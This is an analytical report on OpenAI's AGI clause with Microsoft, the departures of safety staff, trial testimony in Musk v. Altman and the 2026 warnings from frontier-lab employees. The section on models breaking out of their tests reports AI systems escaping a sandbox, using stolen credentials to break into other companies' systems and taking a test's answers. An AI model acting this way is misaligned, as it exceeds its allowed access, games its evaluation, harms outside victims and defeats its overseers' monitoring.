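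Siegler called the earlier arrangement, in which OpenAI's board decided whether AGI had been reached, a huge conflict of interest. He thought the panel was an improvement but doubted that its members could define AGI when nobody else could. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* welcomed an outside check on the company's boasts. It also claimed that the deal made AGI a formal, technical milestone, but the announcement contains no technical criteria. The Decoder complained that the companies had not published the criteria or said who would sit on the panel. Alex Heath, in Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*, thought the arrangement looked like a recipe for a nasty lawsuit, which seems likely given the billions of dollars at stake each year.

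These critics did not stress another limitation of the panel. It could stop OpenAI from claiming AGI too early, but it could not act if the company built AGI and kept quiet, because only OpenAI could start the process. The financial terms gave OpenAI little reason to keep quiet, but it might have had other reasons, such as avoiding attention from regulators.

The public protection OpenAI had described was mostly gone by this point. In 2019 the clause was supposed to deny Microsoft access to AGI. Under the 2025 agreement, Microsoft could use models built after AGI until 2032, subject to unspecified "appropriate safety guardrails". The remaining dispute was mainly about money, exclusivity and research secrets.

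### From February to April 2026

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's biggest rival in cloud computing. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows Microsoft. The same day, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft saying that their own agreement still stood. It said that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. The companies did not publish the definition.

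The contractual incentives were the same as in October, but the Amazon deal gave OpenAI another reason to want AGI verified early. The joint statement confirmed that customers could buy basic access to OpenAI's models only through Azure, even when the sale came from the partnership with Amazon. Under the October terms, that exclusivity would last until AGI, so verification would have let OpenAI sell the same access directly through Amazon.

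Two months later the companies removed that incentive. The terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April never mention AGI:

- OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap that the companies did not disclose.
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.
- Microsoft's licence for models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.
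- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company.

Willison and Directions on Microsoft both took the words about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. They are clearly right about the payments, since declaring AGI no longer saves OpenAI money or costs Microsoft any. But the announcement does not mention the confidential research methods. Microsoft could still lose access to them early if a panel verified AGI, unless the companies dropped that term too.

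Both sides gained some certainty. An early declaration of AGI could no longer stop the payments to Microsoft, and those payments now had a cap and a final year even if nobody agreed that OpenAI had built AGI. Heath concluded that access to computing from Amazon and other suppliers was worth more to OpenAI than "whatever AGI meant". That fits the terms, because OpenAI gave up a possible escape from the revenue share and got the freedom to sell everywhere at once.

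### Bargaining chip or practical trigger?

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* says that a scientific milestone had become "a bargaining chip". The history of the clause mostly supports this. OpenAI and Microsoft changed the contractual consequences of reaching AGI while negotiating investments, a restructuring or cloud rights, and they cited no discovery about machine intelligence as the reason. Microsoft reportedly used its veto to press for a weaker clause, and the agreement that ended the deadlock did weaken it.

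The best defence of using a profit figure or a panel's verdict to define AGI is that a contract needs a trigger someone can verify. A judge asked to apply the Charter definition would hear respectable experts on both sides. Lawyers often avoid this problem by using a substitute that is easier to check. For example, a drug company may owe its partner a payment when a regulator approves a medicine, because approval has a date, whereas people could argue for years about how well the medicine works. Either measure could serve the same purpose for AGI without capturing what intelligence is.

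This justifies using a substitute, but it is a weaker defence of the two substitutes that Microsoft and OpenAI chose. A drug regulator follows published rules and belongs to neither party. The panel's rules and members were not public, and the profit test depended on a hypothetical ability to earn. The companies eventually found triggers that anyone can verify, namely the years 2030 and 2032 and a fixed sum of money. They could have used dates and sums from the start if they had only wanted to divide the proceeds.

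In 2019, OpenAI told the public that this clause reserved AGI for humanity, which makes the charge more serious. There is nothing wrong with companies bargaining over contract terms when only their own interests are involved. But OpenAI and Microsoft later exchanged this reservation for shares, cloud contracts and a longer licence, in negotiations where humanity was not represented.

OpenAI's executives could use the term AGI more freely once no payment depended on it. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have had to convince a panel of outside experts before it gained anything from Microsoft by declaring AGI. By September 2026, when Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, a declaration could no longer end the revenue share, so he was not trying to get out of it, and nobody had to verify his claim. OpenAI still had an interest in making the claim because it had customers and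 investors to impress.

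## Why did safety staff lose confidence in OpenAI?

While OpenAI was bargaining with Microsoft over what AGI would change, many of the employees working to make AGI safe were leaving. The best-known departures came between April 2024 and January 2025. Several of those who left gave their reasons publicly, and their complaints differ more than headlines about an "exodus" suggest. One researcher could not get enough chips for his team, while another thought no company could behave responsibly in a race to build AGI. In May 2026, a former member of a disbanded safety team testified under oath about the closure of OpenAI's safety teams.

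### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) admitted that the company had no way of steering such a system or "preventing it from going rogue". The company gave the team four years to find one.

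The plan needed a great deal of computing power because the team wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a vast scale to align more capable systems. The team would first have to make sure that this AI was trustworthy by using other AI systems to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone, searching automatically for bad behaviour, and training some models to misbehave on purpose to see whether the tests caught them. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

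Ten months later Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed the team's regular allocation every quarter, and senior managers routinely turned down its requests for more. The sources said that Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Leike publicly confirmed part of this, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

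It is less clear that OpenAI had broken its promise by then, because the promise had no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, and described three ways to read it. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year. The team would then have received these amounts:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
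|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% every year, adding up to 20% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1% or 2% a year at first, the rest at the end | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 14–17 |

According to a summary by Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only about 1% or 2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of the July 2023 chips, it is well below 5% a year, but OpenAI could still have meant to fulfil most of the pledge in the fourth year. If it is a share of a supply that had since doubled, 2% would equal 4% of the July 2023 chips, which is close to 5% a year.

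The late schedule would have been strange for research that OpenAI wanted finished in four years, since most of the chips would have arrived after the first three. OpenAI had a better defence in the wording of its pledge, which committed the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not to one team. It had also said it expected many teams to contribute, so work elsewhere in the company could count towards the 20%. When Kahn asked for comment, OpenAI could have said what it was counting, but it did not respond.

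The repeated refusals are more damaging than the missing percentage, because under almost any reading of the pledge, a company that intended to keep it had good reason to approve requests from the team it had created to do that work. The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and people close to a team tend to think it deserves a bigger budget. Still, they agreed on the main fact, and Leike described the shortage under his own name.

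Sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. That account is worse for OpenAI because it would mean the company fell short of its pledge even while Sutskever, its chief scientist, was there to defend it.

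### Products before safety

Leike announced his resignation in May 2024 and explained why in a series of posts on X. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and said they had finally "reached a breaking point".

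Sutskever resigned the same week but expressed nearly the opposite view, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. It is hard to know how fully this polite farewell reflected his views, because he had tried to remove the chief executive six months earlier, though he had also said publicly that he regretted doing so. He then founded a company to build safe superintelligence, and Leike joined Anthropic.

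Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work, but their idea of that work differed from his. They put much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about controlling far more powerful ones, and wanted "a very tight feedback loop" between building and testing.

There is a good case for focusing on models that are close to release, because testing them can find real faults, whereas a method for controlling a hypothetical superintelligence may turn out to be irrelevant. But when OpenAI announced Superalignment, it explained why such testing might not be enough. Its methods depended on people judging what an AI had done, and people would not be able to judge the work of systems much smarter than they were. If that is right, a company could test every model carefully, find nothing alarming, and still have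 no method that worked on the next model.

OpenAI said it had merged the Superalignment team into its wider research organisation. Holmes considered the case for the change in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model can influence it earlier, but they lose a leader whose job is to argue for their budget. The dispute over chips suggests that Superalignment had too little of that support even as a separate team.

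Outsiders can't directly check whether OpenAI put products ahead of safety, since the company has published no comparison of its spending on the two. Altman's later comments at least support Leike's claim that they disagreed about priorities. According to Tech Brew, Altman told the New Yorker in 2026 that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", and that OpenAI would still run safety projects, or at least "safety-adjacent" ones.

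### Losing trust in the leadership

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, working on how companies and governments should handle advanced AI, and quit in April 2024. He told the news site Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". He doubted the people who would decide what to do with the results of safety research, so more chips for that research would not have answered his complaint.

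He gave his reasons in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He thought OpenAI was "fairly close" to building AGI but not ready for what would follow. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying departments had a growing say in what was fit to publish. His worries began before the board crisis, but the removal of three directors who cared about AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal". He also felt Altman and Brockman had been consolidating power since then, though he admitted he could not see what went on behind the scenes.

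Kokotajlo based part of his case on OpenAI's public conduct. As he remembered it, the plan in 2022 was for AI companies to assess the long-term risks of AGI and make voluntary commitments about what they would do if a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Legislators could then use those commitments as a template. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to put safety requirements on the most powerful models. He called this, at least in some sense, "a betrayal of the plan".

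That August he and William Saunders, another former employee, wrote a letter to California politicians saying that OpenAI's objections to the bill did "not seem in good faith". They wrote that they had joined the company to make powerful AI safe and had resigned because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop its AI systems". The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* quotes the passage and notes that Anthropic supported the bill with some reservations. The governor vetoed it in September.

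Kokotajlo had expected voluntary commitments to lead to binding ones, but when a bill proposed binding ones, OpenAI argued against it. Opposing one bill does not prove that a company has given up on regulation, since a sincere supporter of AI safety laws could think this one badly drafted.

### How many people left?

The most quoted figure for the departures comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. Nearly half had left in a matter of months. Besides Sutskever and Leike, those who left included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who also went to Anthropic, and Jeffrey Wu, a lead author of the GPT-2 paper. Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated and thought people were "individually giving up".

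Kokotajlo had left the company four months before he gave these numbers. He still had friends there, so the numbers were probably close, but they depended on his own judgment of who counted as working on AGI safety. Other OpenAI staff worked on the safety of its existing products. Some researchers from the disbanded Superalignment team had moved to teams where, Kokotajlo said, they could continue similar projects.

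OpenAI did not dispute the numbers when it replied to Goldman. A spokesperson said the company was proud of how capable and safe its systems were, agreed that rigorous debate about AI risks was crucial, and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. By then OpenAI had created a committee to advise on safety and security decisions and appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board.

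Half the team left within months, but AI researchers change jobs often, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the turnover in OpenAI's other research teams. The loss looks larger relative to the whole company, which was growing. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and 1,700 by October 2024. Very roughly, AGI safety went from 4% of the staff to 1%.

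The number of departures is also weak evidence of why each person left. Kokotajlo suspected that the others shared his views but said he could not speak for all of them. Wu did criticise the company afterwards, telling Vox that "the original nonprofit has been disempowered" and that its mission now meant whatever was profitable.

Some prominent researchers were less worried about the loss than Kokotajlo was. Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered the fear of AI threatening humanity overhyped and said AGI was decades away. If they were right, a company could reasonably move people from AGI safety to the problems of existing products. Progress since 2024 has made their forecast look much too confident, which weakens that argument.

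### "Neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready"

Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI, most recently as senior adviser for AGI readiness. His job was to tell the executives and the board how prepared the company was for AGI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any of its leading competitors, nor the world was ready.

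This was milder than it sounded. By "ready" he meant able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and for people's benefit. He did not expect OpenAI's leaders to dispute that the company was unready. He was describing OpenAI in 2024, and he left open whether it would be ready by the time AGI arrived. He thought recent appointments to its board were a step in the right direction, though he expected to spend the rest of his career working on the remaining gaps.

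He gave several other reasons for leaving and said he could not rank them. He wanted to publish more freely. He accepted that a company may restrict what its staff publish, but said "for me the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be less biased about the industry, and to be seen that way. He felt he had done much of what he came to do, since he had already told the executives and the board what the gaps were. He advised others to work at OpenAI, particularly on safety.

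Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage was not the first person at OpenAI to run into trouble over research. Altman had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. This incident and Kokotajlo's account of the chilling effect make it likely that limits on publishing were a real grievance and not just a polite excuse.

Obsolete suggests that Brundage was being tactful. Perhaps he had finished telling the executives what to do, but they were not listening. He might also have softened his criticism to avoid scaring safety-minded people away from a company where they could still do some good. The theory is plausible, but nothing Brundage wrote confirms it, and any friendly resignation letter could be read the same way. His own words support only the claim that he, the person OpenAI employed to judge its readiness, thought it was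 not ready and that he could do more about it elsewhere.

OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team as he left. Its economists moved under a new chief economist, and the rest joined other teams. A newly formed "Mission Alignment" team took over some of the work. It was the second time in six months that OpenAI had closed a group concerned with the long-term risks of the AGI it was trying to build.

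### A "really bad equilibrium"

Steven Adler spent four years at OpenAI, where he led safety work on product launches and on more speculative long-term systems. He left late in 2024 and announced his departure on X on 27 January 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, quotes him saying he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and reports that he wondered whether humanity would survive until he retired.

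Adler mainly blamed competition. "Today, it seems like we're stuck in a really bad equilibrium", he wrote. In economics, an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. Adler argued that even if one developer wanted to build AGI responsibly, others could cut corners to catch up, which pushed everyone to go faster. No laboratory had solved alignment, he said, and the faster they raced, the less likely any of them was to solve it in time.

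Brundage had described a similar trap three months earlier. He added that companies cannot easily verify how careful their rivals are, so each tends to assume the others are cutting corners or soon will. He also thought commercial incentives sometimes encourage safety, but that relying on them to prevent unfamiliar or unlikely disasters would be irresponsible.

Adler had a convenient example in that day's news. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had apparently matched the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and Altman responded that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. This shows that a rival could change OpenAI's timetable within days, though not that OpenAI skipped any tests to meet the new dates.

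Adler's complaint would need a different remedy from Leike's. OpenAI could have addressed Leike's on its own, by giving him the chips he wanted and putting safety ahead of a product launch. If Adler is right, a more cautious OpenAI would have fallen behind less cautious rivals, and only rules that bind all of them would help. He asked the laboratories to be candid about what "real safety regs" would be needed to stop the race.

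### Rosie Campbell's testimony

Former employees mostly made these complaints on social media and to reporters, but Rosie Campbell made hers in court. She worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, later on Brundage's AGI Readiness team. Elon Musk's lawyers called her as a witness on 7 May 2026 in Musk v. Altman, his suit accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission.

Campbell told the jury that OpenAI had become less interested in research and more interested in products, and that it had closed both of its long-term safety teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness. The Mendocino Voice (2026) places both closures at the end of 2024, but OpenAI had disbanded Superalignment in May of that year. OpenAI offered the members of Campbell's team other jobs, but she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, and she doubted that the company could achieve its mission without that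 work. About half her team left, according to a Business Insider report republished by SarkariForms as *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*.

Not all of her testimony helped Musk. When the board fired Altman in 2023, she had signed the staff letter asking for his return. She said she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its employees would go to Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She also said that xAI, Musk's own AI company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. She was judging OpenAI against its own promises about safety, which it could have broken while still being more careful than a rival.

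During cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous computing power, like that supplied by Microsoft. She conceded that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The following week, Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports.

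Which of them is right depends on what the mission requires. An organisation could try to make AGI benefit everyone through research and policy, without training the largest models itself. But some safety research is expensive too. The Superalignment plan relied on vast computing power, and OpenAI could hardly have offered a fifth of its chips without raising the money to buy them. The need for money therefore explains much of OpenAI's commercial turn, but it does not explain why so few of the chips went to the team OpenAI had promised to support.

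### The launch in India

OpenAI was also accused at the trial of bypassing its internal safety board, which was supposed to review new models before release. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director until November 2023, said in a recorded deposition that this happened when GPT-4 Turbo was launched in India. According to SarkariForms, she said Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's legal department told him the model did not need the safety board's review.

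Murati described what seems to be the same episode. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), she said under oath that Altman had incorrectly told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth at the time, she answered "no". Her evidence on this point is stronger than McCauley's because Altman made the statement to her and she was in charge of the company's technology.

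Musk's lawyers also complained that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 before OpenAI's safety review. They put a list of such allegations to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom they had paid at least $300,000 as an expert on nonprofits. He said that if the allegations were true, a nonprofit board could not accept a release without a safety review, even if the model later proved safe. Schizer was relying on one side's account, but the principle is sound because a safety review gives little protection if a chief executive can skip it whenever he expects the model to pass.

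### A verdict about the calendar

None of this testimony led to a finding about OpenAI's conduct. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as "untimely", according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder (2026).

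OpenAI won the case because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury neither accepted nor rejected what Campbell, McCauley and Murati said, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI abandoned its mission. Musk announced that he would appeal. The judge suggested that he would struggle, because the date the time limit expired was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

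Even a ruling on the merits of Musk's claims might not have settled much about safety. The jurors would have had to decide whether the founders' early exchanges with Musk created a charitable trust, and whether Altman and Brockman later violated it and enriched themselves. They could have done so without deciding how many safety researchers a company needs before it builds AGI, or how many chips those researchers should have.

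## Why did the warnings spread in 2026?

Until 2026, most public warnings from inside the frontier developers came from people who had already left OpenAI. In July 2026, ten weeks after the verdict in Musk v. Altman, more than a thousand employees of rival companies signed a joint letter about the pace of AI development. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed him.

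### Models that broke out of their tests

Developers test whether a model can hack by letting it try inside a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger research prototype had both escaped from a sandbox during a cybersecurity test. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the models reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They then used stolen credentials and other flaws to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the test. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that they also hacked a second company, Modal Labs.

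OpenAI had set the models a test in which stealing the answers was a way to score higher, but nobody had told them to attack anyone. The incident is a small, real example of capable systems pursuing a goal in a way their developers did not intend. OpenAI's monitoring also failed. Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own testing.

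ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that about a week later Anthropic announced that its models had also left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Meta had a similar incident, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he had to argue largely from forecasts about future systems, but by 2026 worried staff could point to a recent case with a named victim.

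### What the July letter asked for

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, reproduced in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems might then improve faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control them. They said society might need to buy time, but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

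They wanted governments and companies to plan how a slowdown could work, including how each developer could check that its rivals had slowed down too, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

A copy of the launch-day list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Jan Leike and John Schulman, who had left OpenAI in 2024, also signed. Musk's xAI was the only conspicuous absence.

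Most employees did not sign. thezvi quotes one estimate, calculated by dividing the number of signatures on the first evening by the number of staff on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, and many people on such staff lists work in sales, recruitment or other jobs outside AI research. Someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared the consequences or never seen the letter. The number of senior scientists who signed is more informative than the percentages, because those scientists know the most about how soon AI might automate their work.

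Nate Soares of the nonprofit MIRI thought the signatories were playing down the danger. He objected to the phrase "to realize AI's potential" because it implies the technology is basically good and needs only some extra care. He also thought "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's hacking incidents to the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous, but defended it as necessary to get so many people to sign. That seems right, but the ambiguity also limits what the signatures show. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he thinks coordinating to slow down is necessary for survival, while a colleague who signed was "not in favor of stopping". Both supported preparing for a slowdown, but we can't tell from the number of signatures how many signatories wanted one.

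OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so it was not a staff revolt. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Supporting it required little of the companies, since it did not commit them to do anything.

### Jacob Coxon's two accusations

Jacob Coxon, one of the signatories, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In posts on X, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself.

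He accused the two companies of different failings. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, OpenAI's staff might keep building even if they were convinced of the danger, as Anthropic's have.

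Coxon called entering this race a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not make. He thought trying to solve alignment at speed would be justified only with extraordinary confidence that no better course existed. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to pace their work, but thought that preventing a global race might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions instead of telling themselves that "it's happening anyway".

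He told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its rivals (*Scoop*, 2026), but he worried that pressure to race would eventually lead it to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He left after four months at the company, two months before his shares there would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI.

A week later he criticized Anthropic more harshly, writing that it had "largely initiated" the race to AI that improves itself and that OpenAI had dropped projects such as its video generator Sora to keep up. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), he disagreed with Anthropic's leaders specifically over whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative to racing.

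### The replies from inside Anthropic

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly to Coxon's posts that "Jacob is correct here" and that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His own estimate of the chance was above 10% within the next decade. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also quotes him as writing that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

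Hubinger considers the risk from current models low, according to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’*, but worries about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. His 10% is a personal judgment, since there are no past cases from which to calculate such a figure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate is more pessimistic than this comparison suggests, because it covers only ten years and the survey questions set no such limit.

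Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote a longer reply, stressing that he spoke for himself and not the company. He said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years, and that senior employees are generally the most worried. He wrote that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible developers would otherwise get ahead. A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

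Marks also wrote that developers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no method that reliably aligns them. "Insofar as there is a plan", he said, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's models.

OpenAI's Superalignment team had a similar plan in 2023, with the same weakness. If the first system has a hidden flaw, it could pass the flaw on to a successor that is harder to check. The plan might still work, since each generation could also find faults that people had missed, but the breakouts in the summer of 2026 showed that even the current generation was not yet dependable.

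### Conduct and an unsolved problem

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks were making two kinds of claim, though they seemed to agree. One is about how a company behaves. For example, OpenAI took days longer than Hugging Face to connect the intrusion with its models, and better monitoring might have fixed that. The other is that nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence, a problem that even a company with excellent monitoring, honest managers and no interest in profit would face.

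Hubinger made the second claim while defending his employer's conduct. Anthropic can be doing its best and still have no plan. But a company that develops more powerful AI without knowing how to align it has chosen to do so, and that choice is part of its conduct. Coxon's criticism of Anthropic is mostly about this choice, so he could call the company irresponsible without having seen it break a safety rule.

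Internal records, incident reports and testimony can show whether a company skipped a test or ignored a warning. Whether anyone can align superintelligence is a scientific question, and a resignation is weak evidence about it. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence bears on both questions, because he leads the work and would probably know if there were one.

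### Departures from Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Bilal Chughtai, a safety research engineer who had signed the July letter, left Google DeepMind. On 16 September, Slashdot reported in a headline that a former DeepMind researcher was also warning that AI could "kill all humans". A warning from someone who had worked at DeepMind made the complaints harder to dismiss as a grievance about one company or as part of the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

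By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. His complaint was about the company's conduct, and was closer to Leike's in 2024 than to Hubinger's. That month the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers altogether.

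Others voiced concern without resigning. Hours before Coxon's first post, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his shares for "a 1% higher chance" of surviving. Slashdot, quoting CNN, reports that dozens of people in the industry publicly supported Coxon.

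Earlier in the year, Mrinank Sharma had left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril". He meant "a whole series of interconnected crises" as well as AI and biological weapons, according to Gizmodo. His letter was therefore much less specific than Coxon's about what AI companies were doing wrong.

### What the companies paused and continued

OpenAI and Anthropic both responded to the summer's incidents with pauses, but neither stopped developing more powerful models.

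| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Paused some evaluations while adding safeguards | Paused some evaluations while adding safeguards |
| Training | Paused training after the Hugging Face incident | Took steps to pause training while it investigated |
| Models involved | Deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and restricted access to it | No equivalent step reported |
| Further development | Began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August | Reportedly working on more powerful models |

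It is unclear how much training either company stopped. Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. If he meant all of it, the pause had ended by 28 August, 38 days after the company disclosed the incident. OpenAI told reporters about the new training run on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, in a briefing about a mathematical breakthrough.

A short pause can still be useful if engineers find and fix the fault. But finding out how a model escaped a sandbox is a much smaller task than learning to align superintelligence, so the end of these pauses was not evidence that the larger problem was any closer to a solution.

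Nolan also reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework, the company's published policy on the safeguards required at each level of capability. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. By late July it had not confirmed whether the incident met the threshold. It said that none of the models it planned to release next had been involved in the attack, and that it had never intended to release the prototype.

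### The companies' answers

Anthropic published no statement about Coxon. When CNN asked for comment, the company pointed to a follow-up post by Hubinger, according to the report carried by KEYT. Hubinger wrote there that Anthropic acknowledges the concern in its risk report but finds little chance of present AI gaining such power. This is a fair answer to anyone who feared that today's Claude was about to kill people, but it doesn't answer Coxon's concern about the systems the company intends to build next.

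The company had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Amodei had also told the New York Times in February that he expected something to go wrong with someone's AI system, "hopefully not ours". He proposed placing independent watchdogs inside AI companies, and Altman and Musk agreed.

OpenAI's fullest answer was its endorsement of the July letter. The company said that AI might at some point advance so fast that the world would need to pace it, and offered to help the US government and other developers build the means to do so. In the days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki went further and called for voluntary slowdowns. In an interview with Bloomberg, Altman attributed at least some of the public's unease to the industry having done "a terrible job" of explaining AI's benefits.

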